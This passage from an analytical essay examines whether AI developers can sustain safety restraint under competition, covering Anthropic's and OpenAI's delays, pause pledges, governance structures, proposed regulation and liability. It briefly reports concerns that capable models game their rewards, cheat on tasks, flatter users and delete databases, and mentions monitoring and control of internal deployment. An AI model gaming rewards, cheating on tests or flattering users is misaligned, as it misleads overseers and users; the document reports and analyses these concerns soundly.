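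These figures are upper limits, because other work continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up for only part of the delay. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. These people would otherwise have been making models more capable, so the transfers may set the company back more in the long run than the six weeks.

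OpenAI put no figure on its losses either. In a statement on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's announcement, it said that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) also reports OpenAI's complaint that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Unlike the volunteers in Fernández Domingos and Han's race game, who could see each other's moves, AI developers often cannot see what their rivals are doing. A developer may therefore assume that a rival is showing no restraint, or fail to notice restraint that it would have been willing to match.

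Google doesn't appear to have slowed its releases. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is openly hostile to Amodei's essay, counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. Google may have paused some training without saying so, but customers that autumn would have seen new products from Google while OpenAI and Anthropic were announcing delays.

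### Finished models held back from release

On 28 September OpenAI halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI gave up any revenue the new model would have earned, but it had begun to release GPT-6 Astra at the start of September. The decision would have been harder for a company with no recent product to sell.

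*Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches essay by a software developer critical of Anthropic, recounts that the company considered its Mythos model too dangerous for the public and restricted it from February to June of the same year. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result. That is his own estimate, and he had an interest in making the sacrifice look large. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

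By the end of November, Anthropic had again paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company's misuse classifiers, programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm, were not yet good enough for more capable models. The pause has no fixed end and is separate from the six-week delay to pretraining, although some news reports treated the two as one. Anthropic had released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models as recently as 9 November, so the pause can have affected sales for only a few weeks by the time of the essay.

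A developer that withholds a model from customers loses revenue for a time, but its researchers can still use the model to help build the next one. METR estimated that about 80 per cent of the recent speed-up at Anthropic probably came from the company's own use of AI. Limits on internal use are therefore a stronger test of restraint. Anthropic says that at least once it delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited its use while it strengthened its monitoring and controls. Amodei described the delays to commercial release and internal use as costly, but did not say how long the internal limit lasted.

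Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want to hold models back for longer. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be made safe enough for the public. Some favoured keeping such models inside the companies, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Her sources also linked the danger to reinforcement learning, because more capable models get better at gaming their rewards. If they are right, limiting releases doesn't address the cause.

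An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI told her it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

### Promises to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped the unconditional version of this pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors raced ahead.

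This is the clearest case in which a developer gave competition as its reason for weakening a restraint. Anthropic's promise now offers the least protection when the race is closest. The new rule therefore resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race with public skill levels, in which a leader with no advantage over its rivals takes no precautions. Anthropic's change did not go that far, since the company kept other safeguards and later delayed training voluntarily.

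In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, to allow itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the decision publicly. The clause protects OpenAI from being the only company with strict rules, but clauses like it also let the least careful developer loosen the rules of the others, as in Polborn's model of dangerous technologies.

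Neither company lost money by making its promise more flexible. If the change leads to more dangerous training, most of the harm may fall on people who had no part in the decision. The case for the change is that a company that keeps its promise and falls far behind loses its influence over the most capable systems, and the remaining developers may be less careful. Whether that argument holds depends on what a more careful company does with the lead it keeps.

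### Steps towards a slower pace

After the Hugging Face incident, developers' public statements moved back towards restraint. In his September essay, Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities and proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, agreed limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which implies that a company that slowed down alone would sacrifice some.

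*El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), a critical article in the Argentine news outlet Infobae, points out that Anthropic's one unilateral step let outsiders observe the company but did not slow it down. The article calls the step a serious measure that no other laboratory had adopted. Outside evaluators would have desks, passes and access comparable to that of internal risk teams, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

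OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly promised to match this step, which was the least demanding one. Elon Musk, who leads the developer xAI, posted that "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither man fully endorsed the plan, and Musk did not commit to any particular policy.

By November Anthropic was working with evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. METR's researchers had spent 12 August to 29 October inside the company, and their findings about its growing speed may have been unwelcome to a developer asking for public trust. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions but can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

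In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei added further voluntary measures to the delay in pretraining. The Japanese news site Mynavi News gives the fullest list in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic has begun to require highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It is also testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, its researchers may not use the model for work aimed at making future models more capable, but they may use it for security and safety research if the company has judged it safe for internal use.

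Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait directly addresses the fact that an unreleased model can help build its successor, but it is short. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. Part of the difference may reflect caution about an untested rule, since he describes the 14 days as an experiment. The rest roughly indicates how much more restraint he thinks a company can accept when its rivals have to accept it too.

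The boundary of the rule is also hard to enforce. Research on making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, could count as safety work and also make its successor more capable. Anthropic itself decides how to classify each project, and Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic has not said anyone outside the company will check how the model is used during the 14 days.

OpenAI responded on 30 November with *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, with stricter safeguards at each stage. The company also decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although it considers these figures commercially sensitive. Publishing them could let rivals judge each other's progress more accurately, which can either help or undermine restraint in the race models. Tech Trenches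 notes that the proposal contains no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

### Whether restraint serves commercial ends

Critics see these announcements as marketing or as an attempt to shape regulation. Over 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had already signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, collected the objections: the companies wanted rules that would suit them, were displaying their virtue, were naive about China, and were asking the government to stop work they could stop themselves. The newsletter said these criticisms had merit but still welcomed the debate.

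After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argued that rules for frontier developers would let established companies shut newcomers out of the market. Such rules hurt a newcomer more than they hurt a company that can pay for lawyers, evaluators and a long wait. This objection applies mainly to Amodei's proposed law. Anthropic's own delay put no burden on newcomers and gave every rival six weeks to catch up.

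Tech Trenches makes a more detailed case against the delay itself. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. Anthropic released products both before and after its warnings. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and new Fable and Mythos models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. The essay announcing the delay came 11 days after the listing. The writer admits he can't prove that anyone planned this timing.

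He also supplies the best evidence that the delay happened. In the prospectus for its share offering, filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month. It listed this among the risks to the business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties, so the company had a strong reason to be accurate. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, but objects that the company described the delay to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership.

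Investors did not visibly punish the announcement. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* put the company's value at around $1.3 trillion at about that time, so the rise added roughly $200 billion. But index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. The essay also contained other news, including the claim that Claude was speeding up the company's replacement of outside software. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors valued the delay, though it makes it less likely that they expected a large loss from it.

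Amodei replies to the charge of self-interest that restraint is supposed to bring commercial benefits, an idea he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He believes that customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He accepts that commercial competition can also lower standards, and that a leading company speeds up the whole field by staying ahead.

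In *Bonus Culture*, competition for staff has the opposite effect. Both effects could operate at once, because some researchers care about pay and others about safety. Amodei's evidence is his experience of recruiting thousands of candidates. He gives no figures and does not compare these practices with ones that spread for other reasons. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that candidates may name a practice because they expect Anthropic to approve of the answer, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want. He also thinks Anthropic's best practices are still badly inadequate, so a race to match them does not justify the faster race towards powerful AI that comes with it.

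A restraint adopted for commercial reasons can still be real, and safety practices that attract staff or customers may last longer than those that depend on an executive's conscience. But competition for reputation may reward announcements more reliably than restraint in training, because recruits and customers respond to what they can see. They can see that a company has postponed a launch or admitted outside evaluators, but not how strongly it optimised a reward or what its researchers did with a new model during a 14-day wait.

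Employees can see more of this than outsiders can, and their accounts are mixed. Several told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and some thought their leaders no longer understood how serious the risks were. They spoke anonymously, and Mills does not report how common these views are among staff. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's record that it sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

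## Arrangements that keep weak incentives in place under competition

A company that promises restraint can change its mind, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A commitment device makes a promise hard or impossible to abandon later. A company's ownership can work as one, and so can a law that also binds its rivals. Restraint can survive without a commitment device if it puts the company at very little disadvantage, or if customers, insurers and courts can see what it achieves.

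### Owners who cannot keep the profits

The managers of a non-profit organisation may not pay themselves its surplus. In 2001 the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer explained why an entrepreneur who wants money might still choose this form. Parents cannot watch a nursery all day, for example, so its owner can save money by employing fewer staff. If the nursery is a non-profit, she can enjoy the savings only as perks, such as a nicer office. They are then worth less to her, so she has less reason to cut quality, and parents who understand this will pay more for a place there.

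In an invented example, providing quality q costs q²/2, buyers pay 10 for each unit of quality they expect, and the owner gets satisfaction worth 2 from each unit she provides. A for-profit owner provides 2 units, because beyond that, extra quality costs her more than the satisfaction it brings. She receives 20, spends 2 and gets satisfaction worth 4, for a total of 22. In a non-profit, where each unit of surplus is worth only half as much to her, she provides 4 units. Buyers pay 40 and the quality costs 8, leaving a surplus of 32, which is worth 16 to her. Satisfaction worth 8 brings her total to 24, so she is better off running a non-profit even though it halves the value of the surplus to her.

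This advantage depends on how much of the price reflects hidden quality. If buyers would also pay 10 for a place at any nursery, however bad, the for-profit owner's total rises to 32, while the non-profit owner's rises only to 29.

Evidence from hospitals suggests that non-profit status does little to restrain the pursuit of revenue. The economist Mark Duggan studied a Californian scheme that paid hospitals more for treating poor patients. Private non-profit hospitals pursued the money as eagerly as for-profit ones. Government hospitals did not, because local governments took the extra revenue. Duggan later found that non-profit hospitals responded more strongly to such payments when they had more for-profit competitors nearby. Stronger profit motives can still do serious harm. Atul Gupta and colleagues estimated that deaths among short-stay patients rose by about 11 per cent when private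 equity firms bought American nursing homes.

Government ownership can weaken the profit motive further. In 1997 Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny compared private and public prisons. Suppose a prison could save $100 by hiring less experienced guards, but the extra violence would do $80 of harm not covered by the contract. A private contractor keeps the whole $100. A public manager needs the government's approval and, in their model, gets at most half of the $20 net gain, so he has little reason to seek such savings. He also has less reason to seek improvements, because the government can often use his ideas without him. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny therefore favour public ownership where cost-cutting could badly damage quality and new ideas matter little, and private ownership where politicians would use public jobs to reward supporters.

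In 2008, Daron Acemoglu, Michael Kremer and Atif Mian extended this argument to competition. In their model, teachers can impress parents by teaching well or by drilling pupils for tests. A private school would like to reduce the pressure to drill, but it has trouble committing to flat pay while it competes for pupils and teachers. A government can keep pay flat because it doesn't depend on fees. The same protection can let staff keep their jobs while doing very little, as with the absent teachers and nurses in government schools and clinics.

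### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's corporate forms bind

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a commercial arm that limited its first investors' returns to a hundred times their money. In October 2025 it dropped the limit and turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. OpenAI had said that it needed far more capital than expected and that investors wanted conventional shares. Competition for capital thus led it to remove the restriction on profits that, in Glaeser and Shleifer's theory, makes a non-profit's promise believable.

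The non-profit OpenAI Foundation still has legal control of OpenAI. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, explains that the Foundation owns 26 per cent of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, thinks the most important concession is that the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. The campaign notes that directors no longer have to put the mission before profit in other decisions.

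These powers have an effect only if the committee uses them. Altman or someone he designates decides for the company whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee would have to overrule that decision. The settlement with Delaware's attorney general requires at least two of the Foundation's directors to stay off the company's board (summarised in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). According to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review, the other nine sit on both boards.

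The Foundation also gains financially when the company grows. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in September, the Foundation's stake would be worth about $364 billion. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, describes a special share that would let the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sold that stake. After a sale, the Foundation could still restrain the company and would have much less money to lose by doing so.

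Even complete legal control may not be enough to keep weak incentives in place. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which then answered to no shareholders, dismissed Altman. He returned four days later, after investors objected and most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute over safety, but a board that blocked a valuable product could face the same threat from staff.

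Anthropic relies on a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company and elect a majority of its directors, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors. The trust elects four of the seven directors, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that one of the four needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. The trust also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

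This structure protects the founders from outside investors, who cannot vote them out for delaying a model. It does much less to stop the founders from abandoning restraint themselves. Anthropic's directors must balance its public purpose against shareholders' interests. Experts interviewed for the Associated Press report *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) say the company has wide leeway in judging whether it benefits society. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or give up opportunities for the sake of its purpose, but this doesn't require it to delay anything. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own.

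Sam Altman said that going public during the present jump in capabilities could press OpenAI to put investors' expectations ahead of safety, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public until its AI models are safe* (Raj, 2026). But OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion privately at the time, and private investors expect returns too.

### The cap on bankers' bonuses

A law can limit the strength of incentives in every competing firm at once. From 2014, the European Union capped bonuses for bank staff whose decisions could endanger their employer. Bonuses could not exceed fixed pay, or twice fixed pay if shareholders agreed.

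A cap on bonuses might increase the value that workers create. In the earlier example, firms competing for workers with hidden talent offered able workers a bonus of 24 per unit, although a bonus of 15 created the most value. Suppose that 40 per cent of workers are able and the law caps the bonus at 15. Firms can no longer use the bonus to sort applicants, so they offer everyone the same contract, with a salary of 594. The average value created per worker rises from 866 to 888, because able workers stop neglecting the unmeasured task. But the able workers' benefit falls from 996 to 969.

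Now suppose one firm, perhaps a hedge fund or a bank in New York, is outside the cap. It can still offer a bonus of 24 and a salary of 342, which able workers prefer to the capped contract and less able workers do not. The able workers leave the capped firms, which then lose 54 on each remaining worker until they cut the salary to 540. A cap that covers only some competitors may therefore move strong incentives to the firms it leaves out.

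Banks under the real cap had a simpler way round it, because it limited the ratio of bonuses to fixed pay. Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner found that European banks raised executives' fixed pay to make up for smaller bonuses. More executives left after the cap, but they were mainly chief executives of banks that were doing badly. The cap weakened incentives, but the researchers found no fall in the risks that banks took. They describe this evidence as only suggestive.

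Britain had opposed the cap from the beginning. In September 2022, after Britain had left the EU, its finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced that he would abolish it. He argued that it had only raised basic salaries or driven business outside Europe. British regulators removed the cap on 31 October 2023, while the EU kept it. The regulators said that it discouraged people from moving to Britain, and that higher fixed pay made it harder for banks to cut costs after losses. Goldman Sachs soon allowed bonuses in London of up to 25 times fixed pay, and JPMorgan allowed up to 10 times.

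The repeal fits the example of a rule that does not bind some rivals, though the cap still lasted almost ten years in Britain. It is less clear that London lost much talent because of the cap. Banks and ministers had reasons to say it did whether or not that was true, and the study of executives found no general departure of good managers.

### Legal limits on AI developers

Amodei's November essay proposes a law for all leading American AI developers, with five elements. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, both set them out:

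- Companies would assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine it for dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, and the government could block it.
- Every company would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already has, on the model of bank supervision.
- Developers would observe a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.
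- An agency would set safety requirements for each level of capability and block models that did not meet them.

The last two would slow developers directly. None would limit how hard a company trains a model towards a proxy, which a regulator would find much harder to check than a date. Testing could still catch some results of excessive optimisation, such as a model that cheats on its tasks.

An opinion article in Financial Express gives the main argument for such a law, which is that safety stops being a competitive disadvantage if the same rule binds every developer.

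Existing law requires much less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise safety concerns. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and it allows the European Commission to have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. None of these laws imposes a waiting period between one model and the next. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026 recommends measures similar to embedded evaluators, but it is voluntary.

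A strong federal law would be hard to pass. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators after the November elections, but most bills need 60 votes to proceed. He thinks Republicans could supply the rest, since four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

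The law would not cover foreign developers, just as the bonus cap did not cover the hedge fund. Hot Air notes that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model published in November, is 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index, and that American companies already rely on Chinese models costing up to 30 times less. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Export controls could make an American limit last longer than Britain's bonus cap did, because advanced chips are easier to stop at a border than bankers. Hot Air doubts this because Chinese companies are finding substitutes for Nvidia's chips. The small gap on the index also makes the lead look less comfortable, although a public test score may miss more important abilities.

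Other critics object that the largest companies would be writing their own rules. Hot Air published a claim that draft legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress covers any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. That is about a hundredth of the computation used to train today's leading models and a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. Such a law would burden much smaller firms, though Amodei says the rules he supports fall entirely or disproportionately on frontier companies.

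Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, likes many of the proposals but says Anthropic has backed only one federal bill. According to Common Dreams, that bill would have overridden some state laws and let the government block models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. Bullock suggests writing the strong bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

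Some safety researchers think even that bill would be too weak. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI argues that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become, so official approval could make a dangerous model look safe. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

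### Cheaper safety and bolder developers

Developers have less reason to evade a restraint that puts them at little disadvantage. Gradient regularisation, for example, improved results with almost no extra overhead, so competition gives a developer no obvious reason to drop it. However, a developer may respond to a safety improvement by taking risks it would previously have avoided.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a version it understands well, or deploy a more powerful version that is more likely to win the race but more likely to cause a disaster for both. Safety research makes each version less dangerous, but it also makes the powerful version more attractive, an effect Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation.

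A calculation with invented numbers shows the effect for one developer whose rival's behaviour is fixed. The cautious version wins half the time and the bold version wins 80 per cent of the time, provided there is no disaster. The developer's payoff is 100 for winning and −100 for a disaster. The payoff for losing is 0 with moderate enmity and −50 with high enmity. The developer chooses the version with the higher average payoff.

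| Reduction in both risks from safety research | Risk of cautious version | Risk of bold version | Actual risk, moderate enmity | Actual risk, high enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% | 5% | 25% |
| 40% | 3% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 80% | 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

With moderate enmity, cutting the risk of both versions by 40 per cent triples the actual risk, because the developer switches to the bold version. The research has to cut the risks by more than 80 per cent to make the world safer than it was at the start. With high enmity, the developer chooses the bold version from the beginning, so any improvement helps. In their fuller model, Stafford and colleagues also find that modest safety improvements are more likely to backfire when enmity is moderate than when it is high.

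Suppose the research that cuts the risks by 40 per cent also raises the cautious version's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. With moderate enmity, the developer then keeps the cautious version, and the actual risk falls to 3 per cent. In this example, research that reduces the performance lost through caution is safer than research that only makes reckless systems somewhat less dangerous.

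Stafford and colleagues also qualify the idea that a wide gap between rivals makes restraint easier. A state that is hopelessly behind gives up, but one that is somewhat behind and dreads losing may cut corners because it cannot win otherwise. If that second state catches up, the shared risk falls.

Their paper is theoretical, and real risk compensation may be weaker. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety features led people to drive more recklessly. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later studied American seat-belt laws and found that wearing belts saved lives, with no significant sign of more reckless driving. AI developers may adjust more than drivers, since they calculate what each safeguard allows them to release.

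### Quality that buyers, insurers and courts can see

Competition can support restraint when buyers notice the quality that restraint protects. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that customers responded to the grades, restaurants became cleaner and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 per cent. But Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the health result with better data in 2019 and could not confirm it. They argued that a large salmonella outbreak before the grades began had made the later figures look like an improvement.

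Sellers can also exploit a published grade by raising it without improving the quality it is meant to measure. David Dranove and colleagues found that after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgeons, hospitals and surgeons avoided sicker patients, who then had worse results. Developers could similarly exploit a reliability score for AI systems by training their models on the test or steering them away from difficult requests.

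Buyers also have to want the hidden quality. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many users complained that it restored the model for paying customers. Some of them were evidently willing to pay for its warm manner. In experiments published that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people rated flattering AI answers as better and were more willing to use the system again, even though the flattery made them less willing to repair a quarrel. Making a model's behaviour more visible to such customers might increase demand for flattery.

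Businesses have more reason to pay for reliability, because an AI agent that deletes a database harms the company using it. The investment firm Menlo Ventures reported in 2025 that businesses chose models mainly for performance rather than price. However, Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and "performance" combines reliability with capability. A convincing test would compare what customers pay for equally capable systems that fail at different rates. The popularity of much cheaper Chinese models suggests that many buyers will accept less assurance if the price is low enough. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, asks in the Associated Press report whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink some of their safeguards as competition from such models grows.

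Insurers could judge reliability on behalf of buyers who lack the expertise. If an insurer charges more to cover a careless system, the system's owner has a reason to choose a better one. In 2025 the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company began combining insurance for AI agents with an auditing standard. Later that year several established American insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, sought permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. An exclusion may also encourage care, because the customer bears the loss, but it doesn't give the customer a price that indicates which system is safer.

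Courts can make a company pay for harm that its customers did not notice when they bought the product. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him false information about a discount. The EU has extended its product liability rules to software, including AI, for products sold from 9 December 2026. In his November essay Amodei opposed weakening existing liability and argued that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from claims. He also thinks liability alone cannot ensure safety, and Mowshowitz agrees, because the incentives do not match the harm.

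A company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but a developer worth $1.3 trillion, as Anthropic was at the end of November, would have an expected loss of at most $13 billion. Liability would make the developer bear only about an eighth of the harm it risks, even if every victim won in court.
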